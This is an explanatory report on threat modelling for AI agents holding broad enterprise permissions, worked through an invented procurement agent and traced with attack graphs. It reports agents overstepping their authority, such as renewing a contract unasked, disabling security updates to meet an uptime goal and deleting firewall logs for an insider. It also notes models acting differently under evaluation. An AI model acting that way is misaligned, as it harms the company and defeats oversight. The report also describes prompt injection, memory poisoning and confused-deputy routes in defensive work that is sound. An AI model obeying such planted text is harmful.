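# Threat modelling for AI agents with broad enterprise permissions

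## AI agents, their permissions and the methods of threat modelling

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code, process invoices and maintain computers, so they give the agents access to many of the systems their employees use. Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find what could go wrong with its security, preferably before anything does. Engineers developed its main methods for ordinary software, long before AI agents existed.

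Agents complicate threat modelling because they connect systems that used to be separate. If the program that reads a supplier's email has no permission to start jobs on the company's servers, the email can't trigger one. An agent that reads email and has that permission creates a route from the email to the servers, even if nobody designed it. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes security teams whose developers already run agents in production without threat models for them.

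### How an agent acts on a company's systems

An agent's language model only produces text. It can act only through a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. A tool is a function the model can call through the harness, such as searching a mailbox or submitting a payment. Memory keeps notes and documents from one task to the next. A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a system.

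In a typical round, the harness assembles text from the company's standing instructions, the task, some notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and whatever document the agent is working on. The model outputs more text, which may include a request to use a tool with values such as a payee and an amount. The harness runs the tool and presents the credential to the target system. That system checks the credential, carries out the request and returns a result, which the harness adds to the text for the next round. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or some limit stops it.

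The company's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model in the same form, so the model can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Conventional invoice software treats a line on an invoice only as data. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes the change as a blurring of data and control paths.

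The system that receives the agent's request offers little protection, because the credential it checks is genuine. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026, describes a hypothetical case involving a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records these actions as a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

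A harness does not by itself confine an agent. OpenAI's guide for security chiefs, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it. A harness on an employee's laptop may be able to run commands and open files there, even if its instructions tell the model not to.

### An unexpected renewal

The same guide, from August 2026, uses a hypothetical case in which all three process invoices to distinguish an agent from an employee and a conventional program. The employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, notices odd details and decides whether to go ahead or ask. The program applies fixed rules very quickly and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use and adapts when information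 is missing.

Then a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and without it invoice processing will stall. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay.

This case involves no attacker. Every individual check may pass because the vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the limit. But the agent lacks authority to bind the company to a contract, and a payment token carries no information about that authority. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to its task and add an approval step outside the agent, so that routine invoices go through but new commitments wait for a person to approve them.

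Employees also renew subscriptions they shouldn't, but they do so one at a time and usually have some idea that a contract differs from a bill. An agent combines an employee's latitude with a program's speed, so a company that relied on the program's rigidity or the employee's hesitation has lost a safeguard it may never have written down.

### Four questions and a running example

A threat model answers four questions: what system the team is dealing with, how it could fail or be attacked, what the team will do to prevent that, and whether the work was sufficient. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto (*What is threat modeling?*), a statement by fifteen practitioners, the last question is whether the team did "a good enough job". *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, a later white paper by the security engineer Adam Shostack (2024), one of the fifteen, uses the plainer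 "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's "enough" is useful because no threat model is ever complete and somebody has to decide when to stop.

For AI systems, Microsoft advises starting with what the organisation must protect, including the integrity of an agent's actions as well as data. It also recommends mapping the system as it actually runs, including the points where prompts are assembled, outside data enters and people give approval. For an agent, the first question therefore covers both the system and what it could damage.

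Consider an invented manufacturer with a procurement agent; all the details and figures are made up. The agent reads email from suppliers, keeps their records up to date and pays their invoices. It holds four credentials:

- a token for the procurement mailbox;
- write access to vendor records, including bank details;
- a payment token, good for up to $50,000 per payment without a second approval;
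- a shared service account (an account that software uses in place of a person), left over from an old project.

That service account can also start jobs in the software deployment pipeline, which puts new code into service. The pipeline has access to the production systems and the backups.

Here, the first question covers the agent, its four credentials and everything they give access to, including the backups. What can go wrong ranges from a payment to the wrong account to the loss of production. To address these risks, the company might call the supplier before changing any bank details, or remove the old account. It can test whether that was good enough by planting a harmless false instruction in a supplier's email and checking whether any money would have moved.

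### What the methods take in and put out

The methods differ mainly in how they look for an answer to the second question.

| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A diagram of components and the data passing between them | A list of threats for each component |
| Catalogues (ATLAS, OWASP) | A description of the system, for comparison with known attacks | The known attacks that apply, often with countermeasures |
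| MAESTRO | The system, divided into technical layers | Ranked threats within and across layers, and a plan |
| Path-based methods | Entry points, connections and permissions | Chains of steps from an entry point to a goal |
| System-theoretic methods | Losses to avoid, and who or what controls what | Conditions under which people and software could jointly cause those losses |

STRIDE is the oldest of the named frameworks in the table. It comes from a memo, *The Threats To Our Products*, in which Microsoft asked product teams to apply it during design. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying responsibility for an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and goes through each element and its interactions, following Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

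Not every threat fits every element. Teaching material from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, reproduces a table from Shostack's 2014 book in which all six threats apply to a running process, while an outside party can only spoof or repudiate. Data flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Data stores are open to the same, with a question mark over repudiation. A short pass over the procurement agent might produce this:

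| Threat | Element | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Supplier | A stranger writes in a known supplier's name |
| Tampering | Vendor records | Someone alters a supplier's bank details |
| Repudiation | Agent | The log names the agent, but no one can tell which email led to a payment |
| Information disclosure | Mailbox | A reply carries one supplier's prices to another |
| Denial of service | Agent | A flood of messages holds up genuine invoices |
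| Elevation of privilege | Agent | The old service account lets it start deployment jobs |

Each row is sound, and most suggest an obvious fix, but the table misses attacks that combine several rows. Suppose a stranger emails in a supplier's name and asks for a change of bank details. The agent makes the change, which its write access allows. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, for $48,000, the agent pays it into the stranger's account, using a valid token and staying below the payment limit. The table lists the false email and the altered record in separate rows, but no row shows that together they can send $48,000 out of the company without a person seeing it.

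The spoofing row and the last row form a worse combination. If text in a false email can induce the agent to use the old service account, a stranger can affect the backups. An analyst who rates the rows one by one will probably give both a moderate score, because separately the email looks like a nuisance and the account looks like a maintenance lapse.

The subscription renewal goes unnoticed for another reason. Elevation of privilege, in the Rose-Hulman wording, means allowing someone to do something they're not authorised to do, which could be stretched to cover an unauthorised contract. But an analyst who inspects the payment interface finds a valid token, a permitted vendor and an amount within the limit, and so has little reason to record anything.

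A careful analyst using STRIDE can follow the interactions from one element to the next, and Microsoft's instructions mention them, but the format does not require it. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) warn of agents that chain together actions that seem safe individually but jointly get around a safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call traditional component-level analysis insufficient because the risks often arise from interactions rather than isolated flaws.

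#### Catalogues of known attacks

A catalogue of known attacks gives analysts examples of threats they would otherwise have to think of themselves when filling in a STRIDE table. ATLAS, a knowledge base that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, records the aims and techniques of attackers who target AI systems, along with case studies and countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the latest phase of a joint project with companies added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and widened the coverage of agents. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, and a filter separates mature threats from emerging ones.

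MITRE's very short entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an adversary who invokes an agent's tool to destroy data, provided the tool can make changes. The entry is useful to the manufacturer because it prompts staff to ask which of the procurement agent's tools can delete anything. They will think first of the mailbox and the vendor records. They will consider the pipeline, which can access the backups, only if someone has already noticed the service account.

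The other widely used catalogue is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. OWASP is an open community for software security, and OWASP (2025) credits the list to more than 100 contributors, with a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The ten categories are:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse and exploitation
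3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure inter-agent communication
8. cascading failures
9. human-agent trust exploitation
10. rogue agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attach real incidents or exploits to most of them.

Some categories cover threats that a STRIDE diagram often omits. One is human-agent trust exploitation. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. Relying on that entry, the assistant assures a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The manufacturer's second approval for payments above $50,000 therefore protects the company only if the approver looks at something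 other than the agent's own summary.

Threat catalogues and criticisms of them both go out of date quickly. In April 2025 Narajala and Narayan found that ATLAS leaned towards attacks on machine-learning models and that OWASP's older list, for language-model applications, did not go far into the combined risks of reasoning, memory and tools. Their alternative sorts nine threats to agents into five domains and maps them onto STRIDE. They describe it as mainly theoretical, and a panel of seven experts reviewed it. In May 2026 the six agencies still wrote that ATLAS and the older OWASP list concentrate on language-model weaknesses, although by then OWASP had published its agentic list and MITRE had extended ATLAS, so part of the complaint was already out of date. Any catalogue will still have gaps, because a list of known techniques cannot include weaknesses specific to one company, such as a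 forgotten service account.

#### Layers, paths and whole systems

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into layers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced it with seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents meet users and business applications. The analyst sorts the system into these layers, checks each against a list of threats, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks the results by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures and then monitors for changes. Huang argues that a new method is needed because STRIDE does not cover poisoned training data, autonomous behaviour or interactions between agents.

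The cross-layer step is the main advance over a component list. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent, uses that access to plant false data in the agent's data store, and so corrupts the next update of the model. Layers suit this kind of attack, which moves through technology, better than they suit the false bank details, since that fraud needs no technical breach and runs through two business records and a payment. The framework is still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the alliance released for open review in June, has ten layers in three operational domains, so a company that modelled its agents with the first version will have to redo some of its classification.

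In path-based methods, the analyst starts with the entry points and permissions and derives the chains that link them to a goal. The result is often an attack graph, a diagram or logical model of the steps an attacker could take. These methods combine well with catalogues. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, its researchers matched the observed behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of the attacks and identified chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. Blocking a chokepoint may cut several attack paths.

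The six agencies recommend system-theoretic methods for AI agents. An analyst using these methods starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept, then works out how people, software and procedures could together cause them, with or without an attacker.

Sources differ on where to begin. OpenAI finds it easier to model discrete parts first, such as tokens, the runtime environment and tools, and then trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential effect. The agencies put more weight on the whole system. For the procurement agent, doing both probably matters more than the order, because the component list identifies the service account but only the path shows why it is urgent. The Threat Modeling Manifesto likewise recommends several representations of a system, on the grounds that no single view is ideal.

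### How much access an agent should have

There is still disagreement over how broad an agent's permissions should be. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to adopt agentic AI while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The agencies argue that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they doubt that anyone can yet predict how it will use them. Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. An agent can also meet a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies imagine one that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Testing gives limited assurance because models may behave differently under evaluation, and small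 changes in meaning can change the results of existing tests. The agencies write that gaps like these make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until tests and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest that organisations consider abolishing a low-value process before automating it.

OpenAI shares the doubt about behaviour but reaches a different conclusion, that the company can allow consequential work without trusting the agent's judgement if a control outside the agent still holds when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. The guide's example is a coding agent that finds planted instructions in a code repository to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose code but cannot merge it. The attempt may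 waste time, but the unsafe changes never reach production.

OpenAI's other reason is that controls which make legitimate work difficult discourage adoption or push employees towards tools that nobody governs. It therefore recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. It also offers three measures for comparing deployments: what an agent can reach, what harm remains possible with the controls in place, and how far the agent can get before another independent decision.

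OpenAI and the agencies have different interests, since OpenAI sells agents, while the agencies are responsible for national security and gain nothing when a manufacturer pays its suppliers faster. Neither document gives figures that could settle the matter, such as how often employees turn to ungoverned tools when controls are tight, or how often agents with narrow and with broad access cause incidents. The guide's claim about ungoverned tools is plausible but unsupported.

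The two positions are also closer than their main statements suggest. The agencies recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy" and human approval before high-impact actions, which implies that they expect agents to take some of those actions. OpenAI wants access to be short-lived and specific to a task. The two sides disagree about whether a company can show today that its boundaries hold. OpenAI is right that a payment limit is much easier to test than a language model. But the agencies' caution is also reasonable, because a boundary protects only the path where someone thought to put it. A limit on the payment token, for example, does not restrict what an agent can do through the service account.

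Under the agencies' rule, the manufacturer's agent would probably read the mail and prepare payments for a person to send. OpenAI's guidance would let the agent pay routine invoices, but its checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds or changes records, and a $50,000 limit alone hardly counts as one. The old service account fails under both documents because they warn against shared, long-lived credentials and procurement doesn't require the right to start a deployment job.

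## Listing agents, credentials and critical systems

The manufacturer can remove the old service account only after someone notices that the procurement agent holds it. An inventory makes people more likely to notice, because it records what the company must protect, which agents and accounts can affect those assets, and who or what can influence the agents.

Listing the critical systems before the agents is safer. An analyst who starts from the backups and asks which accounts can change them will find the deployment pipeline and then the service account, without knowing anything about procurement. OpenAI's checklist starts with the agents, as does *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which proposes a scheme for governing machine identities, the accounts, keys and tokens under which software acts.

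### Ranking the critical systems

A critical system is one whose loss, corruption or disclosure would seriously harm the organisation or others. For each candidate, the team estimates the harm if outsiders read its data, if someone altered the data and if the system stopped, and how hard each harm would be to reverse. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be difficult to detect afterwards.

Reversibility needs a separate estimate because it does not follow from the size of the harm. An outage of the invoice system may stop a day's work but have no effect a week later. A leaked price list may do no harm on the day, but the leak cannot be undone once a competitor has read it. In a scoring model they present as provisional, Kurtz and Krawiecka similarly point out that reading data changes nothing in the system, yet the disclosure may be irreversible.

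The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also classify agents' actions by likelihood. The team should estimate likelihood only after tracing the access paths it depends on. If the team assumes too early that nobody would attack the backups through procurement, it could leave the backups out of the analysis.

The invented manufacturer might rank its systems like this:

| Rank | System | Disclosure | Corruption | Outage | Hardest part to reverse |
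|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backups | Serious | Severe | Slight, unless production fails too | Loss of every good copy |
| 2 | Production systems | Moderate | Severe | Severe | Damage that the backups cannot repair |
| 3 | Payments | Moderate | Severe | Moderate | Money the recipient has moved on |
| 4 | Vendor records | Moderate | Serious | Slight | Payments already sent to a false account |
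| 5 | Procurement mailbox | Moderate | Slight | Slight | Supplier prices that have leaked |

The company ranks each system by the worst harm its compromise could cause, because an average would understate the importance of the backups. The backups rank first. Losing them on an ordinary day would not interrupt operations, but they make damage to the production systems reversible, so an attack path that reaches both is worse than two separate paths that each reach one. The deployment pipeline holds little of value itself, but it has the same rank as the backups because it can change them.

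### Recording each agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka's registry records each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access grants, associated systems and next review date. OpenAI also wants an inventory to list the actions each agent can take and to cover pilots as well as agents in production. A threat model also needs a record of the inputs that can influence each agent and the people or programs that may invoke it.

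| Field | Entry for the procurement agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of procurement |
| Purpose | Keep vendor records current and pay routine invoices |
| Inputs | Supplier email and attachments, purchase orders, vendor records, the agent's own memory |
| Tools | Read and send email; change a vendor record; submit a payment; send requests to internal systems |
| Credentials | Mailbox token, vendor-record access, payment token, old service account |
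| Who may invoke it | Eight procurement employees and a timer that checks for new mail |

The tools field should list actions, because a service's name shows little about what an agent can do with it. OpenAI points out that searching tickets and administering the ticket system carry very different risks. For example, the procurement agent's developers added its last tool to fetch purchase orders, but the tool can send a request to any internal system that accepts the service account.

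Credentials are easy to undercount. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes ambient authority, the access an agent gets from the environment where it runs. If a server keeps keys in its settings, a tool running there may be able to use them even though nobody issued them to the agent. Goel built a small test agent on GPT-5.1, and without safeguards it behaved unsafely in all ten runs of the scenario with secrets in the environment. Ten runs of a deliberately exposed agent are weak evidence of how often this happens in companies, but they justify searching both the server and the agent's configuration for credentials.

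The entry for who may invoke the agent is technically correct but misleading, because the timer starts a run whenever mail arrives, so anyone who knows the address can start one. Other agents that send the agent requests also belong in this field. The record should include agents that act on its output, because its mistakes can spread to them.

### Comparing access before and after deployment

To find out which business processes have gained access, the team lists who and what could affect each critical system before and after the agent was deployed, then compares the two lists. If the agent is already running, the team can reconstruct the earlier list by working out what access would remain without it.

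| System | Could affect it before | Could affect it after | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor records | Finance staff | Finance staff and the agent | Supplier email can lead to a change of bank details |
| Payments | Finance staff | Finance staff and the agent, up to $50,000 a payment | Supplier email can lead to a payment |
| Deployment pipeline | Engineers and a reporting script that uses the old service account | Engineers, the script and the agent | Supplier email can lead to a deployment job |
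| Production systems and backups | Administrators, and whoever can start pipeline jobs | The same groups, which now include the agent | Supplier email can lead to changes in both |

The agent's procurement role explains the payment row and partly explains the change to vendor records, but it doesn't explain the last two rows. The old service account has connected the company's most public input, an email address, to its highest-ranked systems.

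Comparing permission lists would have missed this. The service account had been able to start deployment jobs for years before the agent existed, so the pipeline's access list stayed the same when the agent took over the account. Only the account's holder changed, but that also changed who can influence how the account is used. The inventory must record the people, programs and inputs behind each account.

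The last row also depends on a property of pipelines that Goel calls privilege amplification. An agent may run in a tightly restricted container, but those restrictions don't apply to the jobs it starts, which run elsewhere, often with production credentials and permission to deploy.

The person responsible for the backups should review the row for the backups, because the head of procurement, who owns the agent, is unlikely to notice that a deployment permission is unusual. A table is enough for a handful of agents, but a company with hundreds will need to store the inventory as a graph and use software to trace the connections.

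### Configured and effective permissions

Configured permissions are those an administrator has assigned to an account by name. Effective permissions are what the account can actually do, given its groups, roles and existing tokens. Kurtz and Krawiecka tell organisations to audit effective permissions. They cite data from Veza, which sells identity software, in which one in 20 machine identities on Amazon's cloud had full administrator privileges.

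For the old service account, the manufacturer would work through five steps:

1. **Direct grants.** The account's own page contains one permission, to read purchase orders.
2. **Group membership.** The old project put the account in a group for integration software.
3. **Inherited roles.** That group belongs to a larger one, whose members may start deployment jobs.
4. **Tokens and cached decisions.** The agent may hold a token from before the latest change, or a system may have stored an earlier decision to allow access.
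5. **Consequences of permitted actions.** A deployment job runs with the pipeline's credentials, which reach the production systems and the backups.

The service account looks harmless to an administrator who stops after the first step. Many permission reports would cover only the first three steps, because the pipeline's credentials don't belong to the service account.

The fourth step matters most when the company tries to remove access. Suppose the agent receives an eight-hour token at 11:55 a.m. and an administrator removes the account from its group at noon. If the pipeline relies on the permissions in that token, the agent can start jobs until 7:55 p.m. OpenAI warns that tokens can stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, and that stopping a task may not cancel a token another service has already received. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and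 its partners, a customer-support agent keeps using cached authorisations after an attacker compromises one of its components. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

An agent's effective permissions can also be narrower than its configured ones. The agent may have write access to every field of a vendor record, but the database blocks the deletion of a supplier with unpaid invoices. The team should test such limits with harmless requests, because the permission list and the documentation may both be out of date.

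### Access that users gain through an agent

An agent with broad permissions can give users access they do not otherwise have. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent helps developers across a company and has credentials for proprietary code and internal services. An employee without access to a code repository asks the agent for the code, and the agent retrieves it. This is a confused deputy problem, because the repository checks the agent's permissions but nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to see the code. Anyone who takes over the employee's account can use the agent in the same way.

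The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

An inventory can expose this before anyone exploits it. For each group that may invoke an agent, the team subtracts the group's own permissions from the agent's effective permissions to find what the group gains. If the manufacturer let warehouse staff ask the procurement agent about deliveries, their gains would include access to suppliers' bank details and the ability to request payments.

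Goel suggests limiting the agent with an on-behalf-of token, which lets it act for a user without exceeding that user's rights. The token needs extra infrastructure and can interrupt work when the user's rights are narrow. It would suit the warehouse staff well. It is less useful when a supplier's email starts a run, because there is no requesting employee whose rights could limit the agent.

### Access that nobody approved as a whole

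Kurtz and Krawiecka define cross-system privilege accumulation as the build-up of access through individually authorised grants whose combined access nobody approved. They rate it critical, the highest of their three levels, though their ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies.

The manufacturer's four credentials could easily have four approvers. The IT department approves the mailbox token, the finance department approves access to vendor records, and the treasurer approves the payment token. A project manager who has since left approved the service account years ago for different software. Each decision may have been reasonable, but none of the four approvers considered whether a stranger's email should be able to change a supplier's bank details and then lead to a payment.

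Ordinary access reviews are poorly suited to catching this. In these reviews, managers and employees confirm that each person still needs each permission. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that this procedure doesn't transfer to agents, whose access then goes unreviewed. Even a diligent reviewer who checked the permissions one at a time would approve all four.

The review has to cover combinations of credentials. Four credentials form six pairs, or 11 combinations of two or more, which a team can discuss in an afternoon. Twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so the team needs a way to choose which to review first. OpenAI's examples suggest starting with two kinds of pair: a source of sensitive data with a way to send it out, and the ability to run commands with unrestricted network access. For the procurement agent, the equivalent is any credential that brings in outside text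 paired with one that can move money or change a system.

### Orphaned, shadow and shared identities

The first version of any inventory will omit some identities. Kurtz and Krawiecka's Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy sets out six areas of control for machine identities, and a companion risk taxonomy defines the risks. The companion taxonomy lists orphaned and shadow identities as separate risks, but it has no category for shared identities, which appear only as a problem of shared credentials.

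| Identity | Meaning | How to look for it | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | An agent or account that remains active after its project has ended | Compare accounts with closed projects and departed owners; look for long disuse | An old account that new software has started using |
| Shadow | An agent that staff deployed outside the formal process | Search computers, code, configuration files and network traffic | Brief scripts, and agents inside virtual machines or a provider's cloud |
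| Shared | A credential that several agents or programs use | Search for copies of the same key; list every program that presents it | Copies outside the searched systems; programs that connect from one machine |

The manufacturer's old account is both orphaned and shared. A search for dormant accounts would miss it because the agent uses it every day. Deleting the account would stop the reporting script, so the company should first give the agent and the script separate accounts with only the permissions each needs, and then revoke the old credential and any remaining tokens.

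The taxonomy's main remedy for orphaned and shadow identities is the registry, along with a named owner for every identity and approval for new ones. Its remedy for shared secrets is to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Denying access this way is effective, but a company that starts before its registry is reasonably complete may stop something important.

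The identity team's list is only a starting point. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a survey by CyberArk, another identity-security vendor, in which such teams were responsible for just 44% of machine identities. They recommend searching source code and deployment workflows first, because 57% of exposed secrets came from source code and 26% from deployment workflows. Those figures are for public GitHub repositories, so they are a weaker guide to a company's private systems.

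#### What searches for shadow agents miss

Shadow agents are the hardest to find because they may never have had a company account. An employee can run one on a laptop under their own permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why the usual searches can miss them. Network monitoring shows only an encrypted connection, often to a service that also carries unrelated traffic, and shows nothing when the model runs on the laptop itself. Software inventories list installed products, but a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer.

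Agents are also hard to identify from behaviour alone, because many ordinary developer tools connect to remote services and run commands in the same way. Canale and Soulis tested this with "behavioural twins", pairs of programs that are identical except that one connects to an AI service and the other to something else. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own Windows detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of them and found every test agent in most runs.

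The test used 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, so its success rate won't carry over to a large company, but its failures are more informative. A single scan had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that ran intermittently. For some shared services, the detector could recognise a connection for only one to five minutes before the computer discarded the record of the service's name. The detector also missed very brief agents, agents that reached a model through an unlisted relay, and agents inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine. It can't find agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, because they leave no trace on the laptop.

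Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could multiply unapproved tools, because an agent can write scripts and set up further agents. In their model, the number of unapproved tools *X* changes each month according to

*X*(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) *X* + ρ*A*

Here δ is the share of tools the organisation retires each month, φ is the share that are agents, and σ is the number of new tools each agent creates. *A* employees use unapproved agents and create ρ tools each. If σφ is greater than δ, the total number of tools grows exponentially. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any company has crossed the threshold. The model is still a useful reminder that finding tools reduces the total only if someone then retires them.

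Kurtz and Krawiecka set a target of more than 80% confidence in the registry's completeness after the first six months. An organisation can estimate how many agents are missing from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate animal populations from two catches. If a search of code finds 40 agents, a search of laptops finds 30 and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two searches have found 50 different agents, so about ten remain. This assumes that the searches are independent. If some agents are hard to find by either method, the true number will be higher than the estimate.

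### When to repeat the inventory

OpenAI calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. Existing tools can also change. For example, a connector that could only read data may gain write access when its supplier updates it. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

A change of model is easy to overlook because the agent's permissions stay the same, but the new model may use them differently. In another of Goel's tests, the agent used a command line in four of ten runs although simple file tools would have been enough. A different model might do so more or less often. After a change of model, the team can keep its list of permissions but should repeat its tests and reconsider any access it had tolerated because the old model didn't use it.

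When a new user group gets access to an agent, the agent's permissions need to be compared with the group's own. Letting the warehouse staff use the procurement agent would change who can reach the bank details, even if the agent itself stayed the same. The same applies to a new source of input, such as a web form that feeds the mailbox.

Other changes happen outside the agent itself. An administrator adds a permission to a group, the pipeline gains access to another system, or the agent's owner leaves the company. None of these would appear in a change request for the procurement agent, so the team needs alerts from the systems that manage groups and staff records. It also needs a fixed review date to catch the changes those alerts miss.

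## Tracing paths from outside input to critical systems

Once the manufacturer has stored its inventory as a graph, the team turns it into an attack graph, which shows the steps open to an attacker. Software can then search the attack graph for routes from a supplier's email to the backups.

### Nodes, preconditions and goals

In the simplest kind of attack graph, a node is something an attacker could control or use, such as a mailbox, an account or a server, and an edge is a step from one node to another. For example, an edge from a service account to a deployment pipeline means that whoever can use the account can start jobs in the pipeline. A path is a chain of edges from an entry point to a goal, which is an outcome the company wants to prevent.

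Many steps have several preconditions, all of which must hold. To divert a supplier's payment, a stranger needs the agent to change the bank details and then to pay the next invoice. But if several steps lead to the same goal, the attacker needs only one of them to work. An analyst who ignores this difference will think the payment token alone is enough to divert money, and may overlook that blocking either the change of bank details or the payment stops the fraud.

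In some early graphs, each node stood for a state of the whole network. If an attacker may or may not hold each of 20 privileges, the network has 2²⁰ states, just over a million. Later graphs use one node per privilege or condition, so they need only about 20, plus the steps between them. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why later graphs handle large networks better.

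MulVAL, an open-source tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in 2005, builds the later kind of graph by logical deduction. The analyst supplies facts, such as which program a server runs and which known flaw that program has, along with rules for when one condition follows from others. MulVAL applies the rules until they yield no new conclusions. Users can add their own rules. A 2013 comparison of seven tools, which Gandhi and colleagues cite, rated MulVAL the easiest to extend and the most scalable.

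MulVAL originally analysed flaws in software. BloodHound, released in 2016, applies graphs to ordinary permissions. It collects the users, groups, computers and administrator rights in a company's Microsoft directory and finds the shortest chain from one account to another, such as from a receptionist's to an administrator's. The company may have allowed every step in that chain. The manufacturer's old service account is the same sort of problem, since it can start deployment jobs only because one group belongs to another.

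### From a supplier's email to the backups

Here is part of the procurement example in a simplified version of MulVAL's notation. `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capitalized word stands for any value that fits. This version adds one invented detail, which is that the reporting script that shares the old service account also reads the vendor records.

```
canWrite(outsider, supplierEmail).
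reads(agent, supplierEmail).
writes(agent, vendorRecords).
reads(reportScript, vendorRecords).
holds(agent, serviceAccount).
holds(reportScript, serviceAccount).
startsJobs(serviceAccount, pipeline).
changes(pipeline, production).
changes(pipeline, backups).

canSteer(outsider, Program) :- canWrite(outsider, Text), reads(Program, Text).
canWrite(outsider, Text)    :- canSteer(outsider, Program), writes(Program, Text).
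canUse(outsider, Account)   :- canSteer(outsider, Program), holds(Program, Account).
canRun(outsider, System)    :- canUse(outsider, Account), startsJobs(Account, System).
canChange(outsider, Target) :- canRun(outsider, System), changes(System, Target).
```

The software derives the path to the backups in four steps:

1. An outsider can write supplier email and the agent reads it, so an outsider can steer the agent.
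2. The agent holds the service account, so an outsider can use that account.
3. The account can start jobs in the pipeline, so an outsider can run jobs there.
4. The pipeline can change the backups, so an outsider can change them too.

The same rules produce a second, longer path. An outsider gets the agent to write something to a vendor record, and the record is then read by the reporting script, which can also use the service account. This path is much less likely to work, because a conventional script should treat the record only as data unless it has a flaw. The path still belongs in the graph until someone has checked the script.

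The first rule deliberately assumes the worst, that anyone who can supply text to a program can steer it. How often this succeeds depends on the model and its defences. At this stage the team is looking for possible routes, and a pessimistic rule makes them less likely to miss one.

### Finding the smallest cut

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path to the goal. The team can find the smallest cut by removing edges one at a time and running the rules again.

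| Edge removed | Path to the backups afterwards | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads supplier email | None | The agent can't do its job |
| Agent holds the service account | Still open, through the vendor records and the script | The agent needs another way to fetch purchase orders |
| Service account can start pipeline jobs | None | None, if neither the script nor the agent needs to start jobs |
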